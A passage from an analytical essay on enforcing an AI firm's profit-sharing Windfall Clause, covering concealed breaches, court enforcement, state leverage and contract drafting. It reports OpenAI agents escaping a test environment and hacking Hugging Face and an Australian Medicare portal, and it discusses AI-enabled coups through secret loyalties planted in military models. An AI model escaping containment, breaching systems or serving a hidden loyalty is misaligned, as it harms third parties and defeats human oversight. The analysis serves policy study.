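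By then the deception had lasted about seven years, counting from the first American sale, and about 11 million cars worldwide carried the software. Fines, compensation, repairs and legal costs have since exceeded €30 billion. American courts sent two of the company's employees to prison, and a German court convicted four more former staff in 2025.

The road tests that exposed this cost less than $100,000. Jan Leike feared that a firm could outspend its opponents by a million to one, but a cheap measurement can sometimes expose a very expensive secret. It worked here because anyone could rent the car and test its exhaust, and the law set a limit to compare the result with. X has no equivalent way to measure the earnings of a company that it doesn't know Y controls. A product that a firm sells to the public is easier to test than its finances or its private training runs, although an AI model,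 like the Jetta, might behave differently when it detects a test.

The size of Volkswagen's bill suggests that penalties alone don't prevent concealment. Its managers either thought they were very unlikely to be caught or didn't consider the risk.

### How long OpenAI took to notice

Two incidents in 2026 show how long OpenAI took to learn what its own agents had done. They are evidence of the company's poor visibility into its agents' actions, not of concealment, because neither involved a breach of contract that OpenAI tried to hide.

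| | Hugging Face attack | Access to Australia's Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI identifies the activity | 19–20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI notifies the organisation affected | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time from first access to notification | 9 days | 83 days |
| Public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | Late September |

The July attack began in a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some of its models' safeguards and put the models in an environment it believed was cut off from the internet. The agents turned an internal store of software packages into a message board, got out, and used exposed passwords to enter Hugging Face's systems, according to the company's report, as recounted in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in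 on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it had been affected too. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face passwords it had found in its own investigation. It realised only then that both companies were looking at the same incident, according to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

The California Attorney General alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's report, its staff detected suspicious activity a day earlier. The two accounts may differ only about when OpenAI understood what it had found, and in both, Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

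There had been earlier signs. The contents page of OpenAI's technical report lists agents using the package store to communicate in May and compromising it in early July, which caused an outage. In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, a researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and apparently probed the site for weaknesses as early as 13 May. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May event, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went further than its report had described. In another case involving the RubyGems software repository, two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's staff realised their AI was responsible only after an outside group, the Nightingale Collective, had found the activity.

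The Medicare incident took much longer to surface. OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. When the agent could not get some of the data from a statistics portal run by the Australian government, it hacked in. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had read patient records, and ministers called the impact minor. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published on 1 December, reconstructs the chronology from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI wrote to the agency responsible on 10 September.

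OpenAI apparently didn't know what had happened for the first 54 days, then knew for another 29 days while the government did not. Nobody has shown that it waited in order to hide anything, but a firm that wanted to hide something would benefit from the same gap. The delay continued after OpenAI emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

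Six days after that email, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", as Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports. California alleges that by mid-November the company had told investigators about more than 80 times it lost control of agents in testing, but had publicly reported only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. Some may have been too trivial to publish, and keeping an incident private is unlawful only if a law or agreement requires disclosure.

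Detection may have become faster. On 20 September an agent escaped its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened, according to the complaint as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

### Who might find out

X would have good reason to watch Y, and a competitor can notice things that a charity would miss, such as a rival buying more chips than its declared income could pay for. Outsiders with no stake may notice things too. Wiedermann-Moeller and the Nightingale Collective both found activity that OpenAI had missed or had not fully described. But in those cases the agents had left traces on other people's systems. If Y breaks a promise about how it trains its models, all the evidence may stay inside Y.

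A firm that lets auditors in may still limit what they examine. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the July attack. It asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July in their 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their review excluded the warning signs in May. OpenAI disclosed the May activity in its own report, but a firm that wanted to conceal a breach could choose dates that exclude it. A contract or a statute can give auditors a wider remit than the firm would choose.

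Investigators also have AI, which can read far more records than people can. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruders. It first tried two of Anthropic's models, but both refused to analyse the logs because the logs contained real attack commands, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. Anthropic had no part in the attack, and its models refused because of a safety filter. But an investigator who relied on a suspect's own models would run the same risk as a court that uses a litigant's AI. Investigators can avoid this risk by using models they run themselves, as long as those models are good enough to follow what the suspect's agents did.

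Employees have often been the best source, because they know which records to ask for and can explain what they mean. Under American securities law, informants whose information leads to a large penalty receive between 10% and 30% of it. But a secret is easier to keep when few people know it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it in seven years is about 6% if 40 people know and about 81% if three people know.

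Volkswagen's history suggests that even these odds can overstate the chance that someone will blow the whistle. The company accepted in its plea that about 40 employees destroyed documents in 2015 as regulators closed in. Yet no employee is known to have told the American authorities about the software until that August, when the authorities were already close to working it out. Colleagues who share the blame, or fear for their jobs, don't decide independently whether to speak. Even so, the plan had to involve many people. Engineers argued about it in meetings, supervisors approved it, and prosecutors later used what they had said and written.

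If AI agents did all the work, Y's scheme would involve no engineers who might object or bookkeepers who might question an odd payment. The few people left at the firm would probably be senior and hold shares in it. They would be the least likely to report a scheme that raised the share price, and the firm could easily work out which of them had talked.

Agents can leave a more complete record than people do, because they work through computers that can log every command. OpenAI was able to find the Medicare incident weeks later because it had kept its logs. But the firm decides what to log and how long to keep it, whereas an employee who sees something wrong can report it to a regulator without being asked.

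## Escaping or defying a judgment

Suppose the distributor has won, and a court has ordered the firm to pay $600 billion for the year's windfall and the surcharge. Most companies that lose a lawsuit pay. If the firm doesn't, the distributor has to ask the court for execution, which works only if banks, police and many others obey the court.

### How a court collects

Courts have several tools, and each relies on different people.

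| Tool | What happens | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Garnishment | The court orders people who owe the firm money to pay the claimant instead | Banks and customers |
| Seizure and sale | Officers take the firm's property and auction it | Marshals or sheriffs, and buyers |
| Receivership | The court puts an outsider in charge of the firm's property or business | Staff, banks and suppliers |
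| Contempt | The judge fines or jails people who disobey an order | Police and jailers |
| Loss of a licence or charter | A state withdraws the firm's permission to operate or its status as a company | Regulators and trading partners |

In the United States, claimants normally collect money through the first three. Courts there generally don't jail people for failing to pay an ordinary commercial debt. Contempt matters more when the court has ordered an act, such as handing over documents or halting a training run.

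A firm is unlikely to keep $600 billion in one bank, but a receiver could also collect what its customers owe it. If the firm sells $10 trillion of services a year, a tenth of it in countries that accept the judgment, the receiver could collect the full $600 billion from customers there in a little over seven months. The firm could respond by cutting off every customer who paid the receiver. A hospital that ran on the firm's system might then ask the court to exempt it from paying the receiver.

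A fine for contempt that starts at $1 million a day and doubles daily passes $1 trillion on the 21st day. But the fine is another debt, and a firm that has kept its assets out of one creditor's reach can avoid paying it in the same way. Jailing an executive is more effective, because executives care about their own liberty as well as the firm's money, but the police have to be able to find them.

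A firm can defy the court by leaving its assets in plain view and refusing to hand them over. It can also keep them where the court has no power, which takes only good lawyers and a friendly foreign country.

### Chevron and the Ecuadorian judgment

Texaco pumped oil in the Ecuadorian Amazon until the early 1990s. Residents sued it in New York in 1993 over pollution, and the company persuaded the American courts that the case belonged in Ecuador. Chevron bought Texaco in 2001, and the residents sued again in Ecuador two years later. In 2011 an Ecuadorian court ordered Chevron to pay about $18 billion. The country's highest court later cut the amount to $9.5 billion, which Chevron has not paid.

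Chevron had almost no property left in Ecuador, so the claimants needed courts elsewhere to enforce the judgment. Chevron sued them first, in New York. In 2014 a federal judge there found that the claimants' American lawyer, Steven Donziger, and his team had won by fraud. The judge found that they had secretly written much of a supposedly independent expert's report and had promised the Ecuadorian judge $500,000 to sign a judgment they wrote themselves. He barred Donziger from enforcing the judgment in the United States or profiting from it. An appeals court upheld his decision in 2016, and an international arbitration tribunal also found fraud in 2018. Donziger denies the bribe. His supporters point out that the main witness to it, a former Ecuadorian judge, had received large payments from Chevron and later admitted exaggerating some of his claims.

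Courts in other countries refused to enforce the judgment mostly for different reasons. In Canada, the claimants tried to seize the property of Chevron Canada, a subsidiary seven levels below the parent. The courts held that it was a separate company and did not owe the debt. Brazilian and Argentine courts held that the dispute had too little to do with their countries.

Chevron's success is poor evidence that a firm can escape an honest ruling, because courts almost everywhere refuse to enforce a judgment that the claimant won by fraud. The Canadian decision is more relevant to AI, since its reasoning would have protected Chevron Canada from an honest judgment too. An AI firm could sign its promises through a parent company with little property and put its data centres and cash in subsidiaries around the world. But the parent would still own shares in those subsidiaries, and a distributor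 with a judgment from the parent's home court could seize the shares and gain control of the subsidiaries. Chevron's creditors couldn't do this because the parent's home was the United States, where the fraud ruling blocked enforcement.

Unlike an oil company, which can't move its wells, an AI firm can also copy its most valuable asset, a model's weights, to another country within hours. A court that seizes one copy leaves the others untouched. But the firm earns nothing from the weights until it has somewhere to run them and customers to pay for the results.

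### Standard Oil and the Ohio ruling

In 1882 the owners of about 40 oil companies handed their shares to nine trustees, who ran the companies as a single business called the Standard Oil Trust. Ohio sued the trust's Ohio company. In March 1892 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the company had no power to join the trust and ordered it to leave. The judges let the company keep its charter because the state had waited too long to ask the court to revoke it.

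The trust announced later that month that it would dissolve. Its trustees began exchanging trust certificates for shares in the separate companies, but about five years later roughly half the certificates were still outstanding and the same men were running the business. A new attorney general, Frank Monnett, began contempt proceedings. The company refused to produce its books, and witnesses described employees burning boxes of records. In 1899 the owners moved their holdings into Standard Oil of New Jersey, because that state let one company own shares in others. Ohio's contempt case failed.

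Standard Oil complied slowly and only formally with the Ohio court, never openly refusing to obey, then used New Jersey law to rebuild what the court had forbidden. This worked until 1911, when the US Supreme Court ordered the New Jersey company to break up. The company did so within months, because the federal government had authority in every state it might have moved to. A firm that moved between countries would face no equivalent authority.

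A firm gains less from complying slowly when it owes a debt, since anyone can see whether it has paid. It could more easily pretend to obey an order to stop developing a certain kind of AI, by closing the project and continuing the work under a new name at an affiliate abroad.

The East India Company had far more power to defy its government than Standard Oil did. By the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India and had more than 200,000 soldiers. But it held its territory and trading rights under a British charter, and Parliament took them away. Parliament began supervising the company in 1773, when the company needed a government loan, and stopped it from trading in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the company's territory and army to the Crown, and the company did not fight. Its directors lived in London, within reach of the police, and its officers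 were mostly British subjects who would probably not have fought their own country. Parliament still took 85 years to do all this, partly because the company had money and many friends in Parliament.

### What a state can cut off

A state can pressure a defiant AI firm by cutting off what the firm needs. The table gives rough guesses about how much transformative AI would weaken that pressure.

| What the firm needs | How a state can cut it off | How transformative AI might help the firm | Who would notice |
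|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Police close or occupy them | It could plan and build sites in several countries, probably over years | Builders, planning officials and satellite operators |
| Electricity | The grid operator disconnects the site | It could speed up the building of private power plants, which still need fuel or a lot of land | Utilities and fuel suppliers |
| Chips | Chip makers and their suppliers stop deliveries | The firm could learn to make its own, probably over several years | Makers of chip-making machines, and customs officers |
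| Payment systems | Banks freeze its accounts | It could set up a private currency within weeks, though customers would have to accept it | Banks, customers and tax officials |
| Staff | Courts order them to cooperate, and prosecutors charge those who refuse | AI agents could replace most of them, as soon as they are good enough | The staff |
| Customers | The state bans purchases | It could not replace them while the firm still wants income from sales | The customers |

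These measures work at different speeds. A chip embargo has almost no effect in the first week, because the firm's existing chips may last for years. A grid operator can disconnect a data centre in minutes. Some data centres have their own gas turbines, but the gas usually arrives through a pipeline that somebody else controls.

The firm could do without its staff long before it could do without physical supplies. Software can replace an accountant as soon as it is good enough, but a chip factory takes years to build, and its most advanced machines come from a single Dutch company, ASML. Robots might build one much faster, but the firm would still need metals and a very large building site, which would give a watchful government time to act.

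A firm with its capacity spread evenly across ten countries would be harder to shut down, since any one government could close only a tenth of it. Disconnecting the firm would also hurt everyone who used it. If its system ran hospitals and the power grid, a government might hesitate to turn it off to enforce a debt to a charity.

### Two American orders against Anthropic

In 2026 the United States tested some of these powers on Anthropic.

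The first dispute was over a contract that let the military use Anthropic's Claude model but forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would name it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

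After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts these events in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In that order, issued on 27 August, the judge held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair process.

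Anthropic lost a second case, about a separate designation under a procurement law. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Secretary could reasonably worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation, whatever Anthropic intended, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge read the law as covering only malicious suppliers. The wider ban remains blocked, but the Department can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

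Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government.

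Exclusion from military contracts did not cripple Anthropic. The company claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, but on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. So even one of the world's biggest buyers may have limited power over a firm with many other customers.

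The second order had a much faster effect. At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To be sure of complying, it disabled both models for every customer, as it explained that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It objected that the government had given only spoken evidence of a narrow weakness in Fable's safeguards, and that recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users was unjustified.

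Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. DW reports that the government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later and that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on an AI protocol. Meanwhile, OpenAI had received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

A government could therefore take a leading developer's best products off the market within hours, using one letter that the company thought was wrong. This is strong evidence that AI firms cannot yet ignore the state, but weaker evidence about a firm with transformative AI. Anthropic had unusual reasons to obey, because it was preparing to raise money from the public and had long supported giving the government power to block unsafe models.

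The contract dispute also shows how a state can limit its dependence on a firm. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see how the military uses the version of Claude it supplied, or interfere with that version once it is in place. A government with its own working copy can confront the firm without immediately losing the system. However, the copy will eventually become outdated and will still behave as the firm trained it to.

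### When nobody inside the firm can refuse

A chief executive who defies a court needs someone to move the firm's money before the bank freezes it and to keep a court-appointed receiver out of the firm's computers.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), argue that this reliance on subordinates is an important check on lawbreaking. Subordinates can refuse an illegal order, and they have a selfish reason to, because a court can punish them personally for obeying. The argument is mainly about governments. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and some of them may not go along. The check would disappear if those posts were held by AI agents loyal only to their superiors, which the article calls "AI henchmen".

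An AI henchman obeys the law only when breaking it would do its principal more harm than good. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who treats the law in much the same way, breaking it when the gain is worth the penalty. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite the philosopher David Luban's "very bad man", who breaks a contract, refuses to pay and obstructs anyone who comes to collect. They think the henchman is closer to the very bad man. A court could order the firm to control its agents, but an agent would still break the law for the firm if it found a way to do so without exposing the firm to punishment.

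Agents like these might even hide their lawbreaking from their superiors, who could then honestly deny knowing about it. A judge might then have nobody to punish, as with a hidden breach.

One of the article's examples, in which a prison warden withholds a prisoner's medicine and the prisoner goes blind, applies less well to companies. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but if an AI agent had given the order and the state was immune from lawsuits, there might be nobody to sue. A company has no such immunity, so a distributor can sue it whether people or agents did the work. If agents did the work, the distributor loses the chance that an employee will refuse, but it keeps its claim on the firm's assets.

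Human refusal is an imperfect check. At Volkswagen, engineers objected to the emissions software but then built it. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor that evening. The refusals didn't stop the dismissal, but they alerted the whole country that something was wrong. Because of the outcry, Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned the following August. If AI agents had run the Justice Department, no resignations would have alerted the public.

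The firm could use obedient agents in the same way to quietly defy a court. Banks, suppliers and customers could still refuse to help it, but they would have to learn about the defiance from someone outside the firm.

### Could a firm take power itself?

In the most extreme version of the objection, the firm is no longer subject to the state. The main work on this is the 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. The report starts from the fact that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation. If AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a handful of people who control the AI may be enough.

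*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes to a coup. Someone could subvert the existing armed forces, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the limits on their power. A firm could attempt the second route on its own, and it would be well placed to help with the other two because it makes the AI systems.

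The first route could begin years before any violence, with a few people at the firm training its models to serve them secretly while behaving normally in tests. The military would buy the models and connect them to its weapons and communications. On a signal, the models would obey the firm instead of military commanders. Davidson and his co-authors call these hidden instructions "secret loyalties". They also worry that if AI takes over AI research, one firm could pull far ahead of everyone else in months, before outsiders had equally good systems for inspecting its models.

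There are good reasons to think states would remain stronger than the firm. They already have armies and nuclear weapons, while the firm would have to start from nothing. Governments spend about 2.5% of world output on their armed forces. In the 2060 example, that would be $6.7 trillion a year, more than the firm's profit of $5 trillion. A state could also send police to a robot factory long before the factory had produced an army. The June order against Anthropic suggests that a government may act early and on thin evidence.

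But the firm wouldn't have to fight every state at once. If its home country accounted for a third of that military spending, it would spend $2.2 trillion, less than half the firm's profit. A state's existing weapons would also be much less useful if the software that ran them was loyal to someone else. The argument that states are stronger is therefore convincing if the firm relies on a private army, but much less so if it relies on secret loyalties in the military's software. A military could reduce this risk by buying from several developers and using each one's models to inspect the others', but only if the market still has several capable developers.

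The legal scholar Scott Veitch expects states to lose control more gradually. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), he argues that autonomous AI is becoming a form of power that is neither legal nor illegal, because an algorithm is not a legal person and sanctions don't motivate it. As governments build AI into their basic functions, they come to depend on something they can't hold to account. He thinks authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as democracies.

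Veitch's argument fits agents that nobody owns better than it fits a bound firm, which a court can order to pay regardless of its software's legal status. His point about governments as customers is more relevant to this objection. Drawing on Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, Veitch notes that many technology companies supply governments with security and surveillance systems. Those governments are reluctant to reveal how the systems work, so they protect their suppliers from public scrutiny.

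### When the state doesn't want to enforce

A firm does not need to overpower a government that is on its side. The government may depend on the firm and fear confronting it, or it may gain from letting the firm keep its money.

In the 2060 example, a 21% tax on the firm's $5 trillion profit would bring its home government $1.05 trillion a year. If the firm could deduct its payment to the distributor, the government would lose about $100 billion in tax, and it would get little in return if the distributor spent most of its money abroad. The government would therefore have a financial reason to side with the firm even if it did not depend on the firm's technology.

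American law gives a friendly president several ways to help a firm escape a judgment. Federal judges rely on the US Marshals Service to carry out their orders, and the president oversees it through the Justice Department. A president can also pardon criminal contempt of court, as Donald Trump did for the former Arizona sheriff Joe Arpaio in 2017, although most lawyers think the power does not extend to civil contempt. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, could also protect a firm, because it shields companies from damages when obeying a government order under the Act makes them break a contract. If two AI firms had agreed to pause a dangerous line of research, the government could order one of them to continue for military reasons, and the other might then have no claim.

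Judges are also reluctant to interfere with national security decisions. In April 2026 the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Department of War's designation while Anthropic's case went ahead. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of a court managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Deference to the government hurt the AI firm in that case, but it could protect a firm from its creditors if a future government argued that seizing the firm's data centres would endanger a war effort.

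The Anthropic dispute also shows that a government may confront a firm whose products it wants. The Department of War banned other contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months. It later talked with the company about using Mythos. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, which probably made the ban easier to consider. If Anthropic had been the only capable supplier, he would have had much less room to punish it.

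A firm's debt may outlast its alliance with a government. A judgment in New York stays enforceable for twenty years, long enough to cover several presidencies, and it accrues interest. The distributor could wait for a president less friendly to the firm or pursue the firm's assets in other countries. A rival that wants to stop a training run can't wait that long. Waiting also wouldn't help the distributor if the firm's AI helped the firm's allies stay in office permanently, as in Davidson's third route to power.

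## Writing an agreement that stays enforceable

Drafters cannot make a future government willing to enforce an agreement, but they can affect how much a court would award and what the distributor has to prove. They can also arrange for the distributor to hold some of the firm's property before any dispute begins.

### What a court would award

*England & Wales & Windfalls*, part of an unfinished series on the Windfall Clause in seven common law countries, treats the lack of useful remedies as the Clause's most serious weakness under English law. How much this matters depends on when the firm breaks its promise.

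If the firm has already earned $5 trillion and refuses to pay, the distributor can sue for a debt. The formula fixes the sum, so the distributor doesn't have to prove its losses. An English judge should have little difficulty ordering the firm to pay $488 billion with interest.

A breach before the windfall is much harder to put right. Suppose the firm promised to keep its most promising AI system but sells it to a company that never signed the Clause. The firm owes nothing yet, so the distributor has lost only the chance of future payments. English courts try to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. But they compensate only losses that both sides, when they signed, could have expected as a "not unlikely" result of a breach. They value a lost chance by estimating how likely it was, and they ignore it if it was no more than "remote speculation".

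Suppose the system, if it worked, would have earned the distributor $488 billion a year forever, starting next year. At a discount rate of 10%, those payments are worth about $4.9 trillion today. If the firm's engineers privately give the system an 80% chance of success, the distributor's expected loss is about $3.9 trillion. A judge who puts the chance at 1% would award about $49 billion, and one who thinks the idea is speculation would award nothing.

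Many judges would be sceptical of the claim that one company is about to earn more than 1% of world output, because it sounds absurd. The best evidence for it would be in the firm's own files. The firm could also quote O'Keefe and colleagues, who support the Clause and argue that directors may lawfully sign it because a windfall is so unlikely that the promise costs the company little. Years later, the firm's lawyers could use the same reasoning to argue that the distributor's loss was speculative.

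A delay before judgment might help the distributor. English courts normally value a loss at the date of the breach, but they can take account of later events. In a 2007 shipping case, the House of Lords reduced the damages for an abandoned ship charter because a war that broke out after the breach would have let the customer cancel anyway. By the same reasoning, a windfall that arrived before the judgment could increase the damages.

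### When a court will order performance

The distributor might prefer specific performance, but English judges order it only when money would be a poor substitute, typically for land or rare goods. The Clause is a promise to pay money, so a judge would probably think damages were adequate. In one exception, the House of Lords in 1967 ordered a man to pay his uncle's widow the weekly sum he had promised when he took over the uncle's coal business. Only the uncle's estate could bring the claim, and it would have recovered almost nothing in damages.

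Judges also won't make a firm break a contract with an innocent third party. If the buyer of the AI system acted in good faith, the distributor can't get the system, even though the sale broke the promise. A sham buyer isn't protected. In a 1962 case, a man who had agreed to sell his house transferred it to a company he controlled, and the judge ordered both of them to hand it over.

A promise that is purely a gift is weaker still. In English law it is binding only if the promisor makes it in a deed, a signed and witnessed document. Even then the recipient can claim damages but not specific performance, because it gave nothing in return. American courts enforce charitable pledges more readily, but the rule that O'Keefe and colleagues rely on lets a judge limit the remedy "as justice requires". A judge might well do so if a charity that had paid nothing claimed half a trillion dollars. California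 and New York also require the charity to have acted on the pledge, though setting up the distributor would probably be enough.

The distributor can easily fix this weakness by promising something in return, such as running charitable programmes or publicising the firm's generosity. *England & Wales & Windfalls* suggests using a deed as well, in case a court finds fault with the exchange.

### Why breach may still be cheaper

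Under the compliance condition, an order to pay only what the firm already owed is a weak deterrent, and adding legal costs barely strengthens it. If losing in court would cost the firm the $488 billion it owed plus $2 billion in legal costs, breach is still cheaper unless the distributor has a better than 99.6% chance of collecting or the firm would lose something else.

An agreement can set a surcharge for breach in advance, but courts restrict such terms. Since 2015, English courts have refused to enforce a sum that is out of all proportion to any legitimate interest in having the promise kept. This test leaves some room for deterrence. In the 2015 judgment that set it, the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park because the operator had good reason to keep spaces free, even though it had lost nothing. American courts are usually stricter and compare the agreed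 sum with a reasonable estimate of the loss.

A high interest rate is probably easier to defend than a large surcharge, because the distributor does lose by waiting. If the contract set the rate at what the firm earned on its own capital (30% a year in the earlier example of delay), the firm would gain nothing by delaying. A court might still reject a rate that high.

Drafters could also set a higher debt and offer a discount for prompt payment. The firm might owe $600 billion, reduced to $488 billion if it pays within 30 days. The English rule against penalties applies only to the consequences of a breach, and missing a discount is not a breach. But judges look at the substance of a term, and they might decide that this one is a disguised penalty.

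### Repairs to the remedies

Several other repairs would make an early breach more expensive, but each has a legal weakness.

| Repair | How it would help | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A panel of experts values the lost chance | Avoids a judge who knows little about AI | The firm will want sceptics on the panel |
| The contract states that a windfall is realistic | Stops the firm from arguing that the loss was speculative | A court may treat the statement as a disguised penalty |
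| The contract names specific performance as the main remedy | May sway an undecided judge | Judges do not let contracts remove their discretion |
| The firm promises shares of a special class | A court is more likely to order delivery of something unique | Existing shareholders may have to approve the new class |
| The distributor becomes part-owner of the AI system through a trust | It could claim its part from some later buyers | It must show which system the trust covers, and an innocent buyer may take the system free of the trust |

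An expert panel might be no more predictable than a judge. Suppose three experts put the chance of a windfall at 1%, 20% and 80%. The firm owes about $1 trillion if the panel uses the middle figure and about $1.6 trillion if it uses the average. The firm will also know more about its own prospects than the experts do, so it can breach when it thinks their estimate will be too low.

Directors would find it awkward to sign the agreed statement that a windfall is realistic. They need the windfall to look unlikely, so that their shareholders can't accuse them of giving away the company's money. They could perhaps say that the chance is small but real. A court might accept this, since the statement doesn't fix a sum and most penalty cases concern fixed sums. Even a term that a court would strike out may deter a firm that is unsure how the court would rule.

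Shares are the most promising fix because the firm can issue them now. If the distributor owns ordinary shares, the firm can't withhold the distributor's dividends without withholding everyone else's. A court is more willing to order delivery of a special class of shares, but that class gives the distributor less protection afterwards because the firm can single it out. Even then, company law usually requires the holders' consent before their rights change.

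The distributor's shares could also lose most of their value. O'Keefe and colleagues would make the shares non-voting and let the firm issue new shares with a prior claim on the windfall, so that the Clause does not deter investors. A hostile board could use that power to issue priority shares to its allies and leave the distributor with very little. Drafters would need to limit how many such shares the firm could issue, and at what price.

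### Subsidiaries, dividends and asset sales

A firm might also try to keep the windfall out of the formula. O’Keefe and colleagues answer three ways of doing this.

The Clause can bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits, so that the firm can't escape it by moving profits to a company that never signed. American companies used to postpone tax by keeping profits abroad, but the Clause can count profits wherever the group earns them. Group accounts would still miss some profits. For example, if a founder personally owns two separate companies, no parent company reports their combined profits, so the Clause should also cover any company under the same person's control.

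Dividend law already stops a firm from paying shareholders money it owes to the distributor, if the Clause is legally binding when the debt arises. It does less to stop the firm from paying large dividends before it owes anything.

In the paper's example of an asset sale, XYZ Corp. owns AI systems that will earn it a windfall. Suppose the systems are worth $9 trillion and the Clause takes two-thirds (a higher rate than any in the proposed schedule, used here to keep the sums simple). If XYZ keeps the systems, its shareholders get $3 trillion and the distributor gets $6 trillion. If it sells them for $6 trillion, the price counts as profit, so the shareholders get $2 trillion and the distributor gets $4 trillion. XYZ should therefore refuse any price below $9 trillion, and at that price the distributor still gets $6 trillion.

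This argument assumes that XYZ receives the full value. Suppose outsiders value one of a signatory's divisions at $50 billion, but the signatory's main shareholder privately believes the division has an 80% chance of producing a windfall. The shareholder gets the signatory to sell the division to another company for $50 billion of that company's shares, then distribute those shares to the signatory's own shareholders as a dividend. The signatory records a profit of at most $50 billion, well below the $268 billion that would trigger payments in 2060. If the division succeeds, the same shareholders own much of the windfall through a company that never signed the agreement.

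To undo the sale, the distributor would have to prove that the division was worth far more than $50 billion at the time and that the buyer knew about the scheme. The law against defrauding creditors may not help, because it applies only if the seller received much less than it gave up, and most outsiders thought the price was fair.

Drafters could forbid the firm from transferring any important AI system unless the buyer also signs the Clause. *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends express bans of this kind because English courts tend to read general duties of good faith narrowly. It also suggests requiring the firm to give the distributor a day's notice before it exchanges intellectual property for shares, so that the distributor can ask a court to stop the deal. Ownership of software can be transferred instantly, so without notice a court could not act in time.

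A buyer who knew about the promise would also find it harder to claim good faith, which is a reason to publicise the Clause widely. But the same analysis advises signatories not to publicise it loudly or urge rivals to sign, because British competition law forbids even informal coordination that distorts trade. If the regulator decided that firms had signed as part of such coordination, their promises would be void and they could face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The regulator is unlikely to decide this, but a firm facing a $488 billion bill would have a strong reason to argue that its own promise was void on these grounds. A public register of signatories might give buyers enough notice without a campaign, and drafters could ask the regulator for its free, non-binding advice before anyone signs.

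### Five safeguards against a powerful signatory

For the fear that the rule of law itself might fail, O’Keefe and colleagues list five safeguards.

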